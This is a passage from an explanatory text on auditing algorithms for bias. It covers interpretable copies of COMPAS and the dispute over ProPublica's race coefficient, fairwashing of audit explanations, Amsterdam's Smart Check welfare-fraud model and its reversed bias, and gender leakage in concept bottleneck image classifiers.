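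Finally, the auditor tests for missing inputs. If the secret model uses an input that the auditor lacks and that helps predict the outcome, the auditor's two models should make their larger errors on the same people. A positive correlation between the sizes of their errors therefore suggests that an input is missing. But the test can fail to detect an input that raises scores without predicting outcomes, and an auditor looking for bias would most want to find that kind of input.

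### Testing the method on known formulas

Tan and colleagues tried the method on a simple published score that predicts whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. The score gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in clothing. They applied the score to 126,457 stops, each described by 40 inputs. The copy recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other input a weight of zero.

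The Chicago data contain 16 inputs, and the police say their score uses eight of them. The copy gave no importance to the other eight, including race and sex, although they were useful in the outcome model. A copy's race curve can be flat while other inputs act as proxies for race, so Tan and colleagues go too far when they suggest that a flat curve also indicates whether the secret model is biased without using race.

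How far an auditor can trust a copy depends partly on its fidelity, or how closely it reproduces the secret model's output. For numerical scores, Tan and colleagues measure fidelity by the root-mean-square error, which is roughly how far the copy's score typically is from the secret model's. They also trained random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read, to see whether a more flexible copy would have higher fidelity.

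| Score | Scale | Error, linear copy | Error, additive copy | Error, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club loans | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| New York stops | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The COMPAS copy is poor, with an error of about two points. An error that large can move a person from low risk (scores of 1 to 4) to medium risk (5 to 7). More flexible models did no better, and training on 3,000 more people lowered the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. The missing-input test gave a correlation between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, compared with at most 0.03 for the other three scores. Tan and colleagues conclude that ProPublica's records probably lack inputs that COMPAS uses.

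### What the copies showed

For COMPAS, the copy and the outcome model showed similar effects for prior offences and for ages 20 to 70. But the copy assigned more risk to Black defendants, and less to white defendants, than the reoffending records supported. It also assigned too much risk to women and too little to men. At ages 18 and 19, the copy predicted low risk, while the outcome model predicted its highest risk. Only 3% of the defendants were between 18 and 20, so the curves are less reliable there.

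Tan and colleagues offer several explanations for these differences but do not choose between them. For example, COMPAS may be too simple to represent how youth combines with other characteristics, or it may use inputs the auditor lacks.

The copy of the Lending Club score, which rates loans on a peer-to-peer lending site, showed no sign of missing inputs. In loans issued from 2007 to 2011, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than in later years. This effect reached 0.2 in the outcome model but was much smaller in the copy. Tan and colleagues think the company may have been slow to update its score. They found the effect without looking for it, which is an advantage of reading every curve instead of testing one protected attribute.

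### ProPublica's race coefficient

ProPublica had earlier built a simpler copy of COMPAS, described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The copy used logistic regression, in which the log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, to predict which of 6,172 defendants received a medium or high score. The inputs were race, sex, age group (under 25, 25 to 45 or over 45), prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending. Being Black added 0.477 to the log-odds.

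ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other things being equal. That figure applies to a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. His chance of a higher score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. If he has five prior offences, the same coefficient for race raises his chance from 45% to 57%, an increase of only about a quarter.

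Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) repeated the regression in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* and also found a large race coefficient, but they argued that it did not show that COMPAS depends on race. Their objection concerns age. According to Northpointe's documentation, COMPAS adds up several parts, and only age and age at first arrest can lower the total. If so, the lowest score at each age should belong to someone for whom everything else adds nothing, so the lower edge of a plot of scores against age should be the age term.

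Along that edge, the raw score (before conversion to the 1–10 scale) fell by 0.056 points per year up to about age 33, by 0.033 per year up to about 50, and by 0.021 per year after that. ProPublica's three age groups only crudely approximate this curve, and the error affects Black and white defendants differently. According to the 2018 preprint of the same paper, the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages fall into ProPublica's middle group, so the regression treats them as equal, but the estimated age term differs by 6 × 0.056 = 0.34 points between them. Because the regression's age groups cannot capture that difference, some of it can appear in the coefficient for race.

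### How a missing input shifts the blame

Leaving an input out altogether has the same effect. Suppose that a secret score adds 1 point for being unemployed and nothing for race. Among people who are alike on every other input, 40% of group A and 20% of group B are unemployed. A copy that has race but not employment will fit the scores best by adding

1 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.20

for membership of group A. The copy correctly describes the average difference in scores, but the secret formula contains no race term. Deleting the race curve from the copy would leave every real score unchanged.

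This is a serious problem for COMPAS, because ProPublica's data omit the 12 COMPAS questionnaire items on work and education and the 10 on substance abuse. Rudin and colleagues therefore also reject the COMPAS curves of Tan and colleagues, although they think an additive model is the right form. The two reconstructions conflict on age, so they can't both describe the real formula. The age term that Rudin and colleagues estimated is highest for the youngest defendants, while the copy by Tan and colleagues gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk.

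Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction also has weaknesses. It requires that, at most ages, somebody in the data has the lowest possible risk on every other part of the score, which nobody can check for the missing questionnaire items. They also found a surprisingly weak link between COMPAS and criminal history. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) discusses a reply from Northpointe, which pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. The pattern became somewhat clearer when they switched to arrests. Northpointe also called the published formula informal, and Rudin and colleagues take the reply to mean that COMPAS may indeed use a curve for age.

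### Does COMPAS depend on race?

COMPAS does not take race as an input, but it may contain proxies for race beyond age and criminal history. For example, one questionnaire item asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimated age term from the scores and predicted the remainder with and without race. Adding race lowered the error of a linear model from 0.573 to 0.562 and the error of boosted trees from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

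But accuracy may improve only slightly even when the gap between groups is sizeable. When a linear model gains a yes-or-no input, its average squared error falls by at most a quarter of the square of that input's coefficient. A fall from 0.573² to 0.562² therefore implies a coefficient of at least 0.22 points, about two thirds of the 0.34 points that come from the difference in median age. The estimate is rough because the records have more than two racial categories and the errors are themselves estimates. The missing questionnaire items could also explain the 0.22 points. Still, these results don't rule out a dependence on race large enough to matter.

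One response is to examine many copies instead of one. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici look for the highest and lowest reliance on race and sex among all models of a given type that predict the COMPAS violence score well. They measure reliance on an input by how much a model's error grows when that input's values are swapped between people. If COMPAS relies on race, directly or through proxies, to the same degree as some model in the set, its reliance lies within the range. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) applies a similar idea to models that predict reoffending itself, and finds that race tended to matter only in models where prior offences did not.

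The dispute about the regression does not affect ProPublica's other main finding. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Counting these errors does not require a readable copy of the model. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica, argues that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. The 2018 preprint shows how such a gap can arise even when a rule does not use race. A rule that predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under, and for nobody else, has a false positive rate about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants. Age is the rule's only input, so the source of the disparity is obvious, and people can argue directly about whether courts should use age in this way.

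### Fidelity and innocent-looking copies

When a secret model makes yes-or-no decisions, fidelity is the share of people for whom the copy gives the same answer. Because a small group has little effect on that share, a copy could disagree with the model on all 31 Asian defendants in the Florida records and still have a fidelity of 99.5%. An auditor who wants to trace a group disparity should therefore measure fidelity separately for each group.

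A company can also exploit the gap between a model and its copy. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, trained opaque models and then searched for short lists of if-then rules that imitated them while looking fairer. Their search minimises

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × disparity + λ × number of rules

where disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the model differ, and disparity is the difference in selection rates between two groups. Raising β makes the search favour fairer-looking rules over faithful ones. From the results, they chose the most faithful rule list with at most half the original disparity.

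| Data | Disparity, original model | Disparity, chosen copy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in US census data | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Florida reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

A careful auditor should reject the Florida copy, which gives the wrong answer for a quarter of the defendants. The census copy is more dangerous because a copy can hide much of a disparity by changing few answers. If two groups are equally large, changing the answers for 3.6% of people, all in the same group, can cut a disparity from 0.13 to 0.058. Aïvodji and colleagues used an auditing tool to rank the inputs by importance, and sex ranked second in the original census model but last in the copy.

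Explanations for individuals are even easier to manipulate. Aïvodji and colleagues found a rule list for every woman in the census data whom they counted as unfairly rejected that gave her the same decision and had no disparity among similar people. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have secured the loan, without mentioning that belonging to the favoured group would also have secured it.

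An auditor can guard against a doctored copy by training one independently on the real scores and comparing its group disparity with the original's. LIME and SHAP can be fooled because they probe a model with artificially altered inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that detect such inputs and respond to them without bias, while discriminating against real people. The resulting explanations looked innocuous even for a model that judged real defendants by race alone. *SHLIME* (2025) addresses defences against this attack. A copy trained only on the scores of real people avoids it, because the copy learns from the discriminatory behaviour itself.

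Auditors can do more when the model's owner cooperates. Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms*, also compare an additive copy with a model of real outcomes, but they improve on the earlier method in two ways. They rank all pairs of inputs by how strongly they interact and include only the strongest, so the copy needs less data. They also use experiments that assign decisions at random, which show how a decision affects each group without the distortions of ordinary records. A lender's records, for example, don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Online shops and advertisers already run such experiments. A court could not release defendants at random, but Enouen and colleagues suggest that in such high-stakes settings an institution could switch randomly between two algorithms it has already vetted.

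## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2023 the city of Amsterdam gave journalists the code and documentation of Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Northpointe has never given journalists such access to COMPAS. The city had made Smart Check interpretable, tested it for bias and corrected the bias it found. When the city then tried the model on live applications, the model was biased in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes each of these stages.

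Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which has the same additive form as a neural additive model but builds its curves from decision trees instead of neural networks. The case is relevant here because of that shared form, and because the city used the model on real applicants and disclosed how its errors were distributed across groups.

### Curves built from trees

An explainable boosting machine starts with a constant. It fits a small tree to the current errors using only the first input, and adds a fraction of that tree's output to the model. It then does the same with each of the other inputs in turn, and repeats the whole cycle thousands of times. The contributions from all the trees that used one input add up to that input's curve, which rises and falls in steps. Smart Check had 15 inputs and therefore 15 curves, not counting any pair terms, which such models can also include.

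Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, contrast Amsterdam's Smart Check with a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021. Rotterdam's model combined more than 60 inputs in one complex calculation, so nobody could simply look up what each input had added. They call both models black boxes to some degree, because Smart Check also uses complex statistics to determine the score for each input. With Smart Check, however, an official could look up exactly how much an applicant's assets had raised the score. The curve relating assets to the score does not show why assets should count that much, and a resident contesting an investigation would probably want a reason.

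### Fifteen inputs and 3,400 investigations

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the person's home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to take over the caseworker's first check, reduce the number of investigations and raise the share that were justified. It sent applications that scored above 0.56 (a logit of 0.24) to the investigators.

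The inputs included earlier benefit applications, total assets and the number of addresses on file. None was a protected attribute, and the city also left out likely proxies such as postal codes. It dropped age and several other inputs after consulting the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council still opposed the project, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

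The model learned from 3,400 past investigations that city staff had labelled "investigation-worthy" or not. The city acknowledged that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas the old process flagged about 7% of beneficiaries.

### Counting the wrong flags

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the first version of the model:

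| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by three of the four measures. It was harsher on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags they received were mistaken.

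The city chose the last measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It considered the false discovery rate too focused on efficiency. By the chosen measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

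The false positive share is easier to calculate than the false positive rate because a city needs to follow up only the people it flagged. The rate also requires knowing how many of the people it didn't flag had sound applications, which the city can't be sure of without investigating them.

Its weakness is that the whole group includes people whose applications did deserve investigation. If p is the share of a group that is investigation-worthy, then

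false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − p)

The figures in the table imply that p was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. If the city had brought the false positive share to 15% in both groups, the false positive rate would have been 0.15/0.40, or about 37%, for non-Dutch applicants and 0.15/0.53, or about 28%, for Dutch ones. The model would have met the city's fairness standard, but non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have been more likely to be investigated than their Dutch counterparts.

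### Which fairness measures conflict

The conflict between measures has an exact form. Write TPR for the true positive rate, the share of investigation-worthy people whom the model flags, FPR for the false positive rate and FDR for the false discovery rate. In any group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR

This follows from the definitions, because the number of wrong flags per correct flag equals both FDR/(1 − FDR) and (FPR × (1 − p))/(TPR × p). For non-Dutch applicants the formula gives 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44, as in the table.

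In work on COMPAS, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this identity to prove that if p differs between two groups, and the model flags some people correctly and some wrongly, the groups cannot match on all three of FPR, TPR and FDR. If they did, the identity would make p/(1 − p) equal too.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores, before any cut-off turns them into decisions. They considered three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people in either group who score 0.7 turn out to be positive. The second is that positive cases have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that negative cases do too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates (the same p) or the model predicts perfectly.

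The theorems rule out full equality on certain sets of measures, but not progress on all of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another". Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, for example, Smart Check flagged about 209 correctly and 137 wrongly. Suppose a better model flagged 250 correctly and 143 wrongly, while nothing changed for non-Dutch applicants.

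| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch, actual | Dutch, better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.0% | 34.6% | 39.3% |
| True positive rate | 59.2% | 44.4% | 53.2% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% | 36.4% |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% | 14.3% |

Every gap shrinks, although the base rates still differ.

The city's own measure is also compatible with equal false discovery rates and equal selection rates. If the model flagged 40% of each group and 35% of those flags were wrong, the false positive share would be 14% in both groups. The groups would then differ in their true and false positive rates, which the city had not chosen to equalise.

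Fairness measures tend to conflict when a correction works like a stricter cut-off for one group. Flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants lowers their false positive share, but it usually lowers their false discovery rate too, because the remaining flags are on stronger cases. That rate was already lower than the Dutch rate, so the gap widens.

### Reweighting the records

The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data so that some cases counted more than others. Investigation-worthy cases counted more if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if they had a non-Western one. The city did the reverse for cases that were not investigation-worthy.

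The standard version of this technique, by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, gives each case the weight

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

In an example with two groups of equal size, 60% of group A and 40% of group B have positive labels, which is 50% overall. A positive case in group A gets the weight 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.30 = 0.83, and a negative one gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.20 = 1.25. In group B, the two weights are swapped. After weighting, half of each group is positive, so group membership no longer predicts the label.

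Nationality was not an input to Smart Check, so reweighting could affect the model only by changing the curves of its inputs. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 60% of A and 40% of B have positive labels. Suppose also that 75% of A and 25% of B have several addresses on file, and that addresses are related to the label only through group membership. Before reweighting, the positive share is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55% among people with several addresses and 45% among the rest, so the model learns a curve that adds risk for several addresses. After reweighting, both shares are 50% and the curve is flat. If having several addresses also predicted errors within each group, the part of the curve that reflects this relationship would remain.

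Reweighting can therefore weaken a proxy without anyone having to identify it. It also changes all the curves at once, so a successful correction does not show which input was responsible for the bias.

In the city's internal tests, the correction nearly equalised the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and this gap, which the city had not examined, grew too. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, an article from the Dutch statistics office about a project in consultation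 with the city, similarly concludes that formulas for making algorithms fairer do not always work and that much depends on the quality of the original data.

### The pilot

Smart Check screened all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 in total, from June to August 2023 (dates from Lighthouse Reports). It flagged more people than the old process had but was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

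In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, announced the end of the pilot, although Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the project's end to autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on consultants from Deloitte.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The city may have overcorrected. It set the weights to offset a gap between nationalities in the training records, and if that gap was smaller or absent among live applicants, the weights would push the model against Dutch applicants. Overcorrection does not easily explain the reversal between men and women, because the city had not reweighted by sex.

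Chance may account for part of the gap between women and men in the pilot. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. That difference of 3.3 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points at the 95% level, so it could have arisen by chance. Neither Lighthouse Reports nor the Pulitzer Center gives margins of error for the pilot.

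When the city tested its old process, it found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate Dutch applicants and women, while the first version of Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants and men. The caseworkers' bias may have produced the opposite bias in the model. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to the investigators on weaker grounds, fewer of those investigations would have found anything, and a model trained on the results would learn that characteristics common among Dutch applicants are signs of low risk. Neither the city nor the journalists report testing this explanation.

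### Biased labels and changed applicants

Reading the curves could not have settled these questions, because a curve depends only on the inputs and labels in the training records. Suppose that in one city, 40% of applications in each of two groups contain serious errors. Caseworkers give all of these a positive label, but in group A they also give it to another 20% of applications, which contain only trivial slips. In the records, 60% of group A's cases and 40% of group B's are then positive. A second city with perfect labels, where 60% of group A's applications really did contain serious errors, could produce the same records. Training would then produce the same curves in both cities.

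Separating the two cases requires evidence from outside the model. For example, a second caseworker could relabel a sample without seeing who the applicants are. New investigations may only repeat the old pattern, as arrest records do where policing is uneven. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) warns of the same effect when officials selectively check one population group.

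The gap between the two groups' average logits depends on how each group is distributed along the model's curves, so the curves alone can't show the effect of a change in the population. Suppose the model adds 0.5 to an applicant's logit for having several addresses on file. If this applies to 40% of non-Dutch and 20% of Dutch applicants, the input raises the average non-Dutch logit by 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 relative to the Dutch average. If the figures among new applicants are 20% and 30%, the input lowers the non-Dutch average by 0.05 relative to the Dutch one, so the bias reverses even though the model hasn't changed.

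Smart Check's scores also depend on the share of positive cases in its training records, which was more than half. If only 7% of live applicants were worth investigating, and positive and negative cases each looked the same as in training, every applicant's log-odds would have been about 2.6 too high. The cut-off would have had to rise from 0.56 to about 0.94 to keep its original meaning. The 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, so the true correction is unknown, but Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low. This kind of error affects the constant β but not the shape of any curve. Raising the threshold would have reduced needless investigations, but would not necessarily have removed the difference between groups.

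### The use made of readability

The city had chosen a readable model partly so it could explain individual flags. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, Smart Check made it "transparent and explainable" which data had led to a flag. The journalists also used the disclosed model to score an imaginary applicant.

Neither the register entry nor the journalists' accounts describe anyone using the contributions to look for proxies. The city tried to exclude proxies when it selected the inputs, before the model had produced any curves. It found the disparity by counting errors in each group, and tried to correct it by changing the weights of the training cases. These steps would have worked equally well with an opaque model. Rotterdam's model was opaque, and an earlier Lighthouse investigation still found it was biased against women, parents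 and people who were not native speakers of Dutch.

Banning obvious proxies in advance has limits because, as Meuwese and colleagues point out, every possible input correlates to some degree with protected attributes. Proxies therefore differ from harmless inputs only in degree, which an additive model can measure. The city could have split the gap in average logits between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants into exact shares for the 15 inputs, flattened the curve with the largest share, and counted the wrong flags again.

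Europe's data protection rules barred the city from giving the journalists individual records, so they sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned only aggregate figures. The journalists asked for counts of correct and incorrect predictions, which they obtained for eight demographic splits in three datasets, before and after reweighting. These counts cannot link a disparity to an input. That would require each input's average contribution for each group, but those averages are also aggregate figures, so privacy law need not have prevented officials from sharing them.

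Contributions might also have given an early warning during the pilot. They depend only on what applicants submit, so the city could have compared the groups' average scores before any investigation had finished. A reversed gap in scores would have been a reason to pause and examine the model. But this check would not have detected a change in how the inputs relate to actual errors.

The arrangement also limited how far outsiders could check the results. Lighthouse Reports had to trust the totals it received, though it saw no sign that anyone had altered them. The city could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test cases. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same.

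### After Smart Check

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told the journalists in March 2025 that Amsterdam would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry still describes the model as more accurate than staff and as treating groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics, but the pilot's results contradicted this.

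Later Dutch research has focused less on the model itself. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) examined Rotterdam's system as a whole, including the officials and rules around the model. They identified five types of hazard and concluded that several major ones would have remained even if the model had been interpretable. Weerts argues that statistics and technical corrections are never enough to detect and prevent discrimination. Under Dutch law, a practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage can still be lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary way of achieving it, and no fairness measure can determine whether a practice meets those conditions.

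Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) recommends that all states prohibit risk profiling in social security. Amsterdam's decision to stop using its model did not end the unequal treatment, because applications went back to the caseworkers whose process the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

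## Gender bias in an image classifier that reasons through named concepts

Smart Check could have one curve per input because each input, such as an applicant's total assets, meant something by itself, but a single pixel in a photograph does not. Concept bottleneck models therefore first use an ordinary network to score the image on named concepts, such as "a stove" or "a necktie", and then predict from those scores alone. If the model treats men and women differently, an analyst can look through the concepts for the ones responsible.

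In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) took a model that recognises what people in photographs are doing, removed the concepts most closely tied to gender, and retrained it. The model's gender bias did not fall. They suspect leakage, meaning that the remaining concepts' scores carried information about gender beyond what their names describe.

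### From pixels to concepts to a class

The second stage, which predicts from the concept scores c₁, c₂, …, c_k, is usually a single linear layer that computes a logit for each class:

z = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k

A concept's contribution to a class is its weight multiplied by its score. If "a stove" has a weight of 0.8 for the class "frying" and scores 1.5 on a photograph, it adds 1.2 to the logit for "frying". The contributions are summed as in an additive model, but each one is a straight-line function of its score instead of a curve, and the scores come from an opaque network.

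The idea is older than modern neural networks, which became more accurate than its early versions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed that it could again reach competitive accuracy. Its models predicted the severity of arthritis from 36,369 knee X-rays through 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and the species of 11,788 photographed birds through 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The training data included labels for the concepts as well as for the final answers.

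They compared three ways of training the two stages. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores that the finished first stage produces. In joint training, both stages learn together by minimising

task error + λ × concept error

If λ is small, the network can distort the concept scores to improve the final prediction. On the birds, the jointly trained model was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the independently trained model and 17.5% for a plain network. On the X-rays, the concept models were at least as accurate as the plain network.

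The design also lets a user correct a concept's score. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that score, and the model recomputes its prediction. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy improved substantially. A correction shows how the model uses a score, which may differ from how the condition itself affects the outcome. For example, correcting the "swelling" score can improve the prediction even if swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it.

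### Concepts proposed by a language model

Labelling every image with dozens of concepts is expensive, so Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) automated the work in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. For each class, they asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things commonly seen around it and its broader category. They then discarded long phrases, near-duplicates and concepts that were too similar to a class name or hardly appeared in the images.

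Oikarinen and colleagues scored the concepts with CLIP, a model that turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score that is high when the phrase fits the picture. They trained one node per concept to follow CLIP's scores, then trained a final layer with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. With 4,505 concepts, their model classified 72% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76% for a standard network.

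The researchers could trace and repair some individual errors. The model mistook a picture of a strainer for a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, because the concept "a hat" had a high score. Setting that score to zero produced the right answer. They also adjusted 10 of the 4.5 million weights in the final layer by hand, which corrected 38 predictions but made 17 correct ones wrong. Such edits can repair only the final layer. When a concept's score was wrong, the researchers could override it for one picture but could not easily correct the network that produced it. Developers have since put a layer of named concepts inside a language model, which has the same limit.

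### Guessing gender from the predicted action

Tong and colleagues adapted the label-free design and tested it on ImSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an action and the people, objects and places involved. They kept 20,792 images of people performing 200 actions, 10,794 of men and 9,998 of women. The genders are nearly balanced overall, but on average 61.5% of the images of a given action show the more common gender for that action. They filtered GPT-3's suggestions down to 1,976 candidate concepts, mostly objects and places such as "a kettle", "a piano" and "a beach". They then removed the concepts that CLIP never rated highly and used CLIP's ratings directly as the scores for the rest.

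To measure gender bias, they used bias amplification, which they compute in three steps:

1. Guess each person's gender from the action that the model predicted, and record how often the guess is right.
2. Take the true actions, replace some of them at random until they are as accurate as the model's predictions, and guess gender from those.
3. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

Suppose that 60 of 100 women are cooking and 40 are repairing something, while among 100 men the numbers are reversed. Guessing "woman" for cooking and "man" for repairing is right 60% of the time. If a classifier labeled the activity wrong in a random 20% of the images, the same guess based on its labels would be right 56% of the time. Another classifier is also wrong on 20% of the images, but its mistakes follow the stereotype, and it labels 70 women and 30 men as cooking. The guess is then right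 70% of the time, which is 14 percentage points more than with random mistakes, and this difference is the bias amplification.

Bias amplification leaves out the imbalance already in the data, but it can also miss unequal error rates. If a classifier made random mistakes on 30% of the women and 10% of the men, the guess would again be right 56% of the time. Bias amplification would be zero, even though the model would be wrong about women three times as often as about men.

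A plain network trained on CLIP's image embeddings was 44.10% accurate and had a bias amplification of 8.68%. The concept model was 41.51% accurate and had a bias amplification of 8.19%, so forcing the prediction through concepts lowered bias amplification by only half a point. Tong and colleagues averaged five runs but give no margins of error, so this difference is uncertain. CLIP alone, choosing among the 200 actions without further training, was 30.74% accurate and had a bias amplification of 7.12%, so it was already biased before anyone trained a classifier on it.

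### 332 contributions to "frying"

The concept model correctly classified one photograph of somebody frying food, and the largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". An analyst who read only these contributions would conclude that the model had recognised the action by its setting.

But the prediction had 332 non-zero contributions, and the smallest 307 added up to about as much as the largest eight. When Tong and colleagues kept only the 25 largest contributions to each class, the model changed its answer to "cooking", with "frying" second. Its original answer, "frying", had therefore depended on small contributions from hundreds of concepts with little obvious connection to frying.

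The explanation is complete in that its 332 numbers are exact and add up to the logit. But it is far too long to read, and the short version describes a model that gives a different answer. An analyst tracing the source of a gender disparity has the same problem, because the disparity can be spread over hundreds of terms that are each too small to notice.

### Removing the gendered concepts

Tong and colleagues trained the final layer to predict gender instead of the action, then ranked the concepts by weight to find those most closely tied to gender. The ten most associated with men included "a necktie", "a football" and "a surgeon", but also "clay" and "a mat". The ten most associated with women included "a blouse", "a nurse" and "a blow dryer", but also "a goal" and "a mixer". The researchers also asked a language model to rate how gendered each concept's name was and selected the 46 highest-rated.

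Removing the biased concepts and retraining the model did not improve fairness. Setting the concepts' scores to zero in the original model, without retraining, lowered bias amplification by 0.5 points for the top 50 concepts in the gender ranking and by 0.3 points for the 46 chosen by name. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points. The concept model's bias amplification was 8.19%, so the larger reduction removed only about 6% of it.

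The two results are consistent because retraining allows other concepts to supply the lost information, as correlated inputs can when a recidivism model is trained without race.

Tong and colleagues hypothesise that the takeover happens through leakage, but their experiment does not rule out ordinary proxies. Concepts such as "perfume" or "a makeup brush" would help to predict gender even if CLIP scored them perfectly, and some of these may have remained after the removal. The researchers also do not report the effect of removing 50 random concepts, which would show how much of the 0.5 points depends on choosing gendered ones.

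### How "a stove" can carry gender

The way CLIP scores concepts makes leakage likely. The version of CLIP that Tong and colleagues used represents an image as 512 numbers, and each concept's score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Imagine a simpler CLIP with only two, where a measures how much the picture looks like cooking and g measures how much the person looks like a woman. The scores might be

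blouse = g
stove = a + 0.3g
oven = a + 0.1g

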